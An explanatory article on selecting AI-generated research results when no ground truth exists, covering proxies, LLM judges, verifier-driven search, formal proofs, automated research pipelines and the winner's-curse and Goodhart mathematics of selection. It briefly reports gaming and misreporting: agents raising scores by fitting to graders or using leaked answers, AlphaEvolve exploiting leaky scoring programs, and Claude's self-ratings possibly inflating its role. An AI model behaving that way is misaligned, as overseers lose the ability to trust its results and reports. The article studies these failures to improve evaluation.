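# How evaluators select AI research results when no ground truth exists

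## What does it mean to select research results without ground truth?

Selecting research results without ground truth means choosing which ideas, experiments or papers to keep when there is no reliable answer about which are correct or good. Journal editors and grant committees have always had to do this. AI systems have made the problem larger because they now produce research faster than people can check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

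Suppose a lab wants a language model to indicate when it cannot answer reliably. It gives the problem to a research agent, an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes papers with little human help. A week later the agent returns a hundred methods, each with code and a short write-up. The lab has the resources to follow up only one, and nobody knows which is best.

Each of the hundred methods is a candidate. The evaluator is whatever scores or ranks them, which might be a test, a model, a senior researcher, a committee or some combination. Ground truth would be a reliable answer, independent of the evaluator, about which methods really make the model more honest. The lab has no such answer, so it might count how often the model says it doesn't know when asked unanswerable questions. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality that matters. A method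 that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect count. Agents can also raise a score through circular validation, by fitting their work to the grader or by using leaked answers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) points out that the score looks the same whether the work was sound or gamed.

The lab could instead give the write-ups to an LLM judge, a large language model that scores, compares or reviews candidates. If the judge reads only the write-ups, it cannot tell a method that works from one whose code accidentally trained on the test questions. This is a blind spot, a kind of flaw or merit that an evaluator systematically misses. Automated checks have blind spots too. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which describes a system that runs coding agents as researchers, warns that the system's task-specific evaluators and rubrics may miss methodological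 errors or reward unintended shortcuts. It recommends that human researchers inspect even the results that pass.

Averaging many judgements shrinks random error, which varies from one judgement to the next. It doesn't reduce systematic error, which recurs for the same kind of candidate. For example, a judge that never opens the code will miss the same flaw on every reading. Peer review has a lot of random error. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions (recounted in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

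### Why the answer may be missing

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the choice has to be made. Whether an idea will influence its field depends on what other researchers do over the following years, but the lab has to choose this month. The delay can be longer than a career. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of supporting evidence, so a referee in 1870 who marked papers down for doubting the aether would have had the support of most of the profession. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

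In other cases, ground truth is too expensive to obtain. The lab could come close to it by having independent teams rebuild all hundred methods and test each on several models, but that would cost many times the budget for following up one. Careful grading is expensive even without replication. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and 3,000 dollars of model use, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The authors had spent months on the question, so they could judge the answer in detail, but they also knew that an AI had written it and may have favoured their own approach. This kind of grading takes experts on the exact question days, so the study covered only two papers. Their judgement is probably among the best available for open-ended research, but it does not establish ground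 truth.

Some answers are too dangerous to obtain. Suppose the hundred methods were meant to stop an advanced model from pursuing hidden goals. Testing them directly would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended, therefore relies on proxies. Bowkis and colleagues list honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws, and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone must then judge how far a proxy result carries over to the model in use. Research on making models more capable mostly avoids this problem because developers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again.

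How well researchers can check the evaluator itself depends on the obstacle. If the truth arrives late, they can score the evaluator's old choices against it. If it is merely expensive, a lab can pay for it on a small sample. If observation is unsafe, neither method works for the case that matters, and researchers must use weaker models or questions that resemble the real one. A single result can face more than one obstacle. A proposed alignment method might be expensive to replicate now, have uncertain influence for years, and be impossible to test directly on the system it was designed for.

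### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Evaluators need ground truth from elsewhere more for some tasks than for others. Following earlier work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Working out what an experiment implies is a fuzzy task because it lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

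Human answers can serve well enough as ground truth even when a task has no exact criteria. Few people could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but nearly everyone can tell. Human judgement is less dependable on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". An expert's approval of work on such a task does not establish that the work is right, and they argue that this endangers plans to automate alignment research.

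Most research mixes crisp and fuzzy questions. In the lab's case, whether the code runs and what it scores on a fixed set of test questions are crisp, but whether that score measures honesty is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues find the same mixture in automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for situations that make another model misbehave. This seemingly mechanical job requires judgement about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present the findings. Kirgis and colleagues make the related point that improving a number step by step does not help an agent choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and it should start over.

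Mathematics and programming have many tasks that a machine can grade. Complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). If automated research depends on such evaluators, it will advance most in the fields that have them, even if other fields are more important. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that science has no procedure for deciding whether a hypothesis is true, so automated research should adopt the working substitutes that science already uses instead of waiting for a perfect verifier.

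### When a program can reject bad candidates

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions, selects results almost entirely by computed scores. The user first supplies a function *h* that turns any proposed solution into one or more numbers, where higher is better (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). To look for the largest graph (a network of points and connecting lines) with a certain property, *h* runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Language models then rewrite some of the earlier programs, *h* scores the new versions, and promising ones go into a database used in the next round. The user can also set tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak candidates drop out before the more demanding tests.

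The language models can make any number of bad proposals without harming the result, because *h* discards them. With this setup, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction for about three quarters and beat it for about a fifth.

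People still decide what *h* measures. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and needed at most a few hours on average to set up each one. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system toward valid solutions. If the resulting verifier is leaky, the search tends to find the gaps. Some of the scoring programs Georgiev and colleagues used could only approximate a condition, for instance by checking that a function is positive at a limited set of points rather than everywhere, and AlphaEvolve exploited the approximation instead of solving the problem.

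Novikov and colleagues note two further limits. Tasks that need manual experiments are out of scope because no function can score them automatically. Some desirable qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are also hard to write into *h*, so users can have a separate language model grade them, even though the system is built around automatic scoring.

Computer-checked proofs come closer to certainty. A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the basic rules of logic, generally by software. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics, as 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much. A day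 later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on the strength of four checks:

1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
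4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including independent ones in different programming languages.

The check on the statement is the only one that software cannot do alone. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that set out the four criteria, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. A reader who knows Lean would spot this quickly, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions, which take people a long time to check.

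The same post counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. A reader who kept only the papers with Lean code would be using a proxy.

A valid proof of the right statement does not show that the question was worth asking. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, discuss Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. They call it impressive but think the code probably has little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the worth of formalizing it lay in what mathematicians could do with the code afterwards. Judgements of importance can also come from AI. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found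 that OpenAI's release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had posed to its model, and that 90 of those 372 appeared on a list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. AI systems had drawn up that ranking, and the proof checker had no part in it.

### Where selection happens

The lab's choice among a hundred methods is one of several selections that a result passes through. The earliest is among ideas, and it can happen quickly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents had six days but gave up their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours. A bad idea that survives this stage still faces later checks, but a dropped idea produces no experiment or paper, so later evaluators have no evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

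Next, an agent selects among experimental runs. It may try dozens of settings for one method and carry forward whichever scored best, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Choosing what to report is a separate step, because a paper can describe the successful run and leave out the others. Readers can learn about the omitted runs only if someone publishes a record of the attempts. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI supplied a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its results.

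Developers select results again when they choose which papers to submit, and conferences and journals do so when they choose which to accept. *The Agentic Scientist* reports sending one of its generated papers to outside reviewers, after people had verified it, and keeping the others for internal evaluation. Developers don't have to disclose such choices. Kirgis and colleagues observe that because generating a paper is cheap, a developer could submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the failures. An acceptance would then be weak evidence of how often the system does good work.

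Finally, someone combines findings into an overall judgement, such as whether a new drug works or whether a model is safe to release. For AI models, Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment. In the research program they examine, it is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing its own goals. There may be far more relevant papers than anyone can weigh together. An agent could pick out the few that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers those are.

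## How do automated research systems choose which results to keep?

An automated research system discards most of its work before any person looks at it. On outcome-gradable tasks, where a program can score the result by an agreed measure, the system keeps whatever scores higher. Kirgis and colleagues list several recent projects that work this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps new versions according to their scores on two programming benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch makes many short attempts at changing the training code of a small language model and compares them on one fixed measure, such as training loss. Anthropic's agents used the same kind of rule when they searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

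Open-ended research has no single metric that identifies the best result. A run can reach high accuracy without testing the intended hypothesis. Systems that write whole papers or propose new hypotheses therefore rely on a language model or a person to choose the best candidate. These systems differ in how much of the work the evaluator sees and whether it assesses candidates separately or side by side.

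### Scoring each run by itself

Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in 2025, carries out research ideas that people supply. It reviews the literature, writes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments, interprets the results, and writes and refines a report. A person can give feedback at any stage or let the system work alone.

Automated research systems mainly select results during the experiments. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, describe this selection as a reward function that scores each finished run between 0 and 1, based on its plan, code, intermediate outputs and final results. The system then builds on the highest-scoring run. If three runs score 0.62, 0.71 and 0.68, the next round starts from the second. The other two may remain in the logs, but the system doesn't use them again.

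Scoring each run separately takes only one judgement per run, and the system can compare a new run with an old one without judging the old one again. However, a score such as 0.71 has no unit, and nothing outside the judge determines what it means. If a run that scored 0.71 would get 0.66 on a second reading, the system has little reason to prefer it to a run that scored 0.68.

Agent Laboratory's reward function does not always choose the best candidate, even when every reported measure favours it. Luo and colleagues used the logs of 20 projects to assemble sets of five candidates whose training, validation and test results all gave the same ranking. In 200 trials, the reward function picked the top candidate 78.5% of the time.

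Some of the evidence given to the reward function should not influence the choice. Researchers normally hold back a test set and use it once, to measure the finished method. If a system uses test results to choose among runs, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how the method will do on new data. Luo and colleagues inverted the test scores and confirmed that these scores influence the choice in both Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

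### Picking one branch from a set

The AI Scientist v2, from the company Sakana AI, explores several lines of experiment at once, organized as a tree. Each node holds an experimental plan, a script that carries it out, and the outcome, and new nodes fix or extend earlier ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the search into four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the node from which the next stage starts.

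Luo and colleagues explain that this evaluator assesses all the nodes together and selects the most promising one, rather than scoring each separately, so evaluation and selection are a single step. The selected candidate goes on to further development or into the paper, and the rejected branches are not developed further. There are no individual scores to show whether a rejected candidate was nearly as good as the winner or far worse.

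A judge that compares candidates side by side does not need a stable scale, because it only has to pick the best one. However, every candidate must fit into one prompt, and their order can affect the answer, so Luo and colleagues shuffled them. On the same kind of test as before, with all measures in agreement, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 82.0% of 200 trials. The difference from Agent Laboratory's 78.5% could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that choosing from a set works better than scoring candidates separately.

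The reward function does not evaluate some of the systems' other choices, such as which datasets to use. Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and told it to select four for its experiments. Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, although the order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest, when the prompt left out the best previous result on each dataset. When the prompt included those results, 47.1% of its choices were at the easiest level.

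These early decisions limit which results the later evaluator can choose from. Agent Laboratory kept the same datasets for the rest of the project, so its reward function compared only runs that used them. If a project had four badly chosen datasets, even a careful judge could only pick the best run on those four, because there would be no runs on better datasets to compare it with.

The percentages come from 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which Luo and colleagues used to write code for The AI Scientist v2. Current models may choose more consistently, but a better model alone would not change what the reward function receives, because the system's design determines that.

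### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist selects hypotheses before anyone has run an experiment, so it has no results to score. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*).

The ranking works like a chess league:

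1. Each new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1200.
2. A ranking agent takes two hypotheses, together with the reviews that other agents have written of them, and decides which is better. For highly ranked hypotheses it simulates a debate of several turns. Lower-ranked ones get a single comparison.
3. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls.
4. Another agent uses the leading hypotheses to write new ones, by combining or simplifying them for example. The new versions do not replace the originals and have to compete in the tournament themselves.

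A hypothesis that loses is kept but drops in the ranking, where it takes part in fewer matches and is less likely to inspire new versions or be noticed by the scientist.

The ratings follow the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If a hypothesis has rating *R* and its opponent has rating *Q*, the expected score of the hypothesis is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400)).

With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After the match, the new rating is

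R + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with an established one rated 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while the established one drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, a third as many, because it was expected to lose.

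With Elo ratings, a research system needs far fewer matches to rank its hypotheses. Matching every pair among 100 hypotheses would take 4,950, but ratings let the system estimate how likely one hypothesis is to beat another even if it has never compared the two. It can then reserve its longer debates for the highest-rated hypotheses.

In the co-scientist, a language model's opinion determines the match score S, whereas in chess the rules determine it, regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves. If the model favours hypotheses with a detailed molecular mechanism, whether or not the mechanism exists, those hypotheses will win. Extra matches will make their lead more secure because the error is systematic. A high rating therefore means that the judge tends to prefer a hypothesis to the others in the pool. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground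 truth.

A single rating also assumes that preferences form a consistent order. A judge might prefer hypothesis A to B because A is more novel, B to C because B is more plausible, and C to A because C is easier to test. The formula still places all three on one scale, but their order may depend on which matches took place.

Laboratory tests provide evidence from outside the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues report three sets:

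- **Leukaemia.** The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Of five that the researchers tested on cancer cells, three reduced the cells' viability. Of three more novel suggestions, one did.
- **Liver fibrosis.** The system proposed three kinds of epigenetic regulator, molecules that affect which genes are active, as targets for treating scarring of the liver. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced signs of fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue.
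- **Bacterial genetics.** Researchers at Imperial College London asked how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. The top-ranked hypothesis matched an answer that their own experiments had already given but that they had not yet published.

These results show that the system can produce hypotheses worth testing, but they provide much less evidence about the ranking. The drug tests covered eleven candidates, and experts screened the leukaemia suggestions before testing, so the success rate reflects human choice as well as the tournament. An effect on cells in a dish is also a proxy for an effect in patients, and most drugs that pass such a test never become treatments. In the bacterial case, a 2023 paper from the same laboratory already contained part of the answer. To measure what the ranking contributes, researchers would need to test some low-ranked hypotheses too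 and compare the success rates.

### Simulating peer review

An automated research system can send a finished paper to an automated reviewer. The first version of The AI Scientist, introduced in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, 2024), included one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reviewer received the paper's text and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, and returned scores for qualities such as soundness and presentation, a list of strengths and weaknesses, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a decision to accept or reject. To make the verdict more consistent, the system generated five reviews and had the model combine them in the role of an area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the referees' reports. Each review cost less than a dollar. The system could use the review to revise the paper or to guide the next round of ideas, so even a rejected paper might influence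 later work.

Lu and colleagues calibrated the reviewer on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. They knew which papers the conference had accepted, and they counted an overall score of 6 or more from the model as an acceptance. For a human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

The automated reviewer agreed with the conference's decision on about 70% of papers, compared with 73% for human committees. It accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 39% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for humans. A lab that used this reviewer as a filter instead of a human committee would lose fewer of the papers that conferences accept but let through more of those they reject. The second error matters more when an agent can produce unlimited papers.

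The comparison is hard to interpret because the human and machine figures come from different conferences with different sets of papers. The 2022 decisions were also public before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Even a perfect match would show only that the reviewer predicts a committee's decisions, not that the accepted papers were correct.

Sakana later submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist v2 to double-blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

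A review affects which results are kept only if the system acts on it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts from a subagent and from outside tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents kept their findings, added caveats, and continued in the same direction. They finished with less than half of their budget for model use spent, so they had enough left to start again. The experts gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

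### Letting a researcher decide

Many AI researchers now hand a task to an agent, wait, and decide whether to use the result. Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume researchers will delegate whole projects this way and judge whether the results advance their work. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents wrote.

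A researcher can inspect a result's code, logs, write-up and fit with other work, but doesn't have time to check all of this for every result. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher with this much work to follow has to judge most results from a summary or a few checks.

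A company that wants to know how often delegation to AI agents succeeds needs a second evaluator to grade thousands of tasks. In its September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that judges whether another agent has done what the researcher asked. The reported success rates cover tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome and exclude those the classifier marked as uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them.

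Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes is reasonable, but it limits what the success rate means. If 40 of 100 delegated tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeeded, the reported rate is 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if every unclear task failed, to 90%, if every one succeeded. The unclear tasks are also likely to include the fuzzier parts of research, so a high success rate on the clear ones may not carry over to them.

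September's rates also counted work that people had steered. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The follow-up report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared in November. Its headline figures cover tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for March and October:

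| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its methodology for this comparison, so these figures aren't directly comparable with September's. The company also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The success rate also varies widely by task. From August to mid-October, OpenAI put success without intervention at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

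An agent can complete a task without producing a result worth keeping. It may run exactly the experiment a researcher asked for, and the researcher may then decide the experiment was a bad idea. OpenAI's researchers seem to notice this difference. The Rundown AI recounts that, in interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

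Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Some of the ratings behind that figure come from Claude itself, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrates its own part. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. By then only one candidate was left for the engineer to accept or reject.

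Publishing the results lets other people reject them later. A day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

The table compares the five mechanisms by the information the evaluator receives, the resources each choice requires, and the kind of work that tends to be selected.

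| Mechanism | Evidence the evaluator receives | Cost | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring (Agent Laboratory) | Plan, code, outputs and results of one run, often including test results | One model judgement per run | Runs that look strong against the judge's own scale |
| Choice from a set (The AI Scientist v2) | Plans, scripts and outcomes of all competing branches | One long model judgement per choice | The branch that looks best beside its rivals |
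| Tournament (AI co-scientist) | Two written hypotheses and their reviews | Many comparisons, some of them long debates | Hypotheses that win arguments before the model judge |
| Simulated peer review (The AI Scientist) | Text of the finished paper | Several model reviews per paper | Papers that resemble those conferences accept |
| Researcher's choice | Potentially everything, in practice what there is time to read | Expert time | Results that seem useful and are quick to check |

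## Why does picking the top-scoring result also pick the evaluator's errors?

A candidate can get the highest score because it is the best one or because the evaluator made a large error in its favour, and usually both are partly true. Economists call the auction version of this problem the winner's curse. If bidders all offer what they think an item is worth, the winner tends to be someone who overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures from a review of such cases. In a 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

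The same thing happens to a single decision-maker who compares estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this version its name. In the paper's example, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, whichever option it is.

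### Quality plus error

Suppose each candidate has a true quality *T*, which averages zero and has variance 1. The evaluator gives it a score

*S* = *T* + *E*,

where *E* is a random error with average zero and variance σ². Both follow normal distributions, and the error has nothing to do with the quality. The scores then have variance 1 + σ².

Quality accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in scores. The best estimate of a candidate's quality from its score *S* is therefore *S*/(1 + σ²), and the rest of the score is expected error. If σ = 1, a score of 3 suggests a quality of 1.5.

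Now let the evaluator keep the highest of *N* scores. Write *m* for the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the winner's expected score is *m*√(1 + σ²). Dividing this between quality and error in the same proportions gives

- expected true quality of the winner: *m*/√(1 + σ²)
- expected overestimate: *m*σ²/√(1 + σ²)

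For the lab with a hundred methods, *m* is about 2.51. If σ = 1, the winning method scores about 3.55 on average, but half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.77. A perfect evaluator would have picked a method with a true quality of about 2.51. The lab gets a method well above the average, but believes it is twice as good as it is. The evaluator is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all hundred methods, so the overestimate comes entirely from looking only at the winner.

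| Candidates | True quality of winner, σ = 1 | Overestimate, σ = 1 | True quality of winner, σ = 2 | Overestimate, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

In this model, adding candidates always helps, but each additional one helps less. With σ = 2, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's true quality from 1.12 to 1.72. Halving σ while keeping 100 candidates raises it to 1.77. Averaging four judgements would halve σ if their errors were independent.

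### When the highest score is still the right choice

The top-scoring candidate can still be the right choice when its score is an overestimate. If σ is the same for every candidate, the lab can divide all the scores by 1 + σ² to get realistic expectations without changing the ranking. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of correction by pulling each estimate toward the group's typical value. The expected disappointment is also smaller when the candidates' true values differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulation results.

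The order does change when the evaluator judges some candidates more accurately than others. Suppose half of the lab's candidates come with replications on several models, so that σ = 0.5, and half rest on a single noisy run, so that σ = 2, with both halves equally good on average. More than 99% of the top 1% by raw score will be single-run results, because replicated results rarely score that high. The average true quality of this top 1% is about 1.1. If the lab first shrinks each score according to its own σ, the top 1% consists almost entirely of replicated results, with an average quality of about 2.2. Ranking by raw score therefore loses about half of the possible gain in quality and rewards agents for weak evidence.

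### A flaw that raises the score

Random errors do less harm than errors that favor flawed candidates. Suppose 10% of the candidates have a flaw the evaluator cannot see, such as having trained on the test questions, and that this flaw raises a candidate's score by one standard deviation.

In an example with 10,000 candidates, 9,000 are sound and 1,000 are flawed, and the flawed ones score one standard deviation higher on average. If the evaluator keeps the top 100, the cutoff is about 2.59 standard deviations above the sound candidates' average, and about 0.49% of them, or 44, pass. The same cutoff is only 1.59 standard deviations above the flawed candidates' average, so about 5.6% of them, or 56, pass. The share of flawed candidates therefore rises from 10% of the original pool to about 56% of those selected.

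If a flaw doesn't affect the score, 10% of the selected candidates will have it, however few the evaluator keeps. If the evaluator could see the flaw and took off one standard deviation for it, only about 0.5% of the top 1% would be flawed. Selecting by score makes flaws that lower the score rarer, and for the same reason it makes flaws that raise the score more common. For a flaw that raises the score, each extra standard deviation of score multiplies the odds that a candidate is flawed by about 2.7.

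The effect on true quality depends on how bad the flaw is. The next table assumes that the flaw makes a candidate three standard deviations worse and that random error is as large as before (σ = 1).

| Share kept | Flawed, if the flaw raises the score | Average true quality | Flawed, if the score is unchanged | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | −0.30 | 10% | −0.30 |
| Top half | 16% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.26 |
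| Top 10% | 33% | 0.17 | 10% | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 56% | 0.01 | 10% | 1.58 |
| Top 0.1% | 74% | −0.08 | 10% | 2.08 |

With the score-raising flaw, moderate selection helps, but stronger selection undoes most of the benefit. The survivors' average score keeps rising as this happens, so the lab could not detect the problem from the scores. The calculation assumes the share of flawed candidates stays at 10%, which will be too optimistic if agents learn what the evaluator rewards.

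### Heavy tails

In the simple model, true quality rises with *N* because extremely large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when they are more common. They considered all candidates that score above some threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have light tails, as normal errors do, the average true quality of those candidates also rises without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, the average returns to that of an unselected candidate, because the candidates are then selected only for large errors.

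Suppose a candidate scores 10. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the likeliest explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because that combination is far more probable than an average quality and an error of 10. Now suppose that quality is still normal but the chance of an error larger than *x* falls off as 1/*x*³. An error above 10 is then only eight times rarer than one above 5, but fewer than one candidate in three million has a quality above 5, so almost every candidate that scores 10 will be an ordinary one with an enormous error.

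Some errors in automated research are probably like this. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research agent for machine learning, warns that bugs in an agent's code can falsely inflate its validation score, and the inflation need not be small.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, although one test was ambiguous and the search for extreme cases was far from complete. A score on a fixed scale, such as a reviewer's 1 to 10, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The problem with such a scale is that good and overrated candidates cluster together at the top.

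### Errors that depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the top scorers are good if the size of the error depends on the candidate's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. Its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for all others. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it tends to zero, which is the average for all candidates. Very few candidates are good enough to deserve a score of 7, and mediocre candidates are so common that more of them reach it by luck.

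Errors may also favour bad candidates systematically. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed normal quality and error with a covariance *c* between them. In the notation used here, the share of a very high score that reflects quality is

(1 + *c*)/(1 + σ² + 2*c*).

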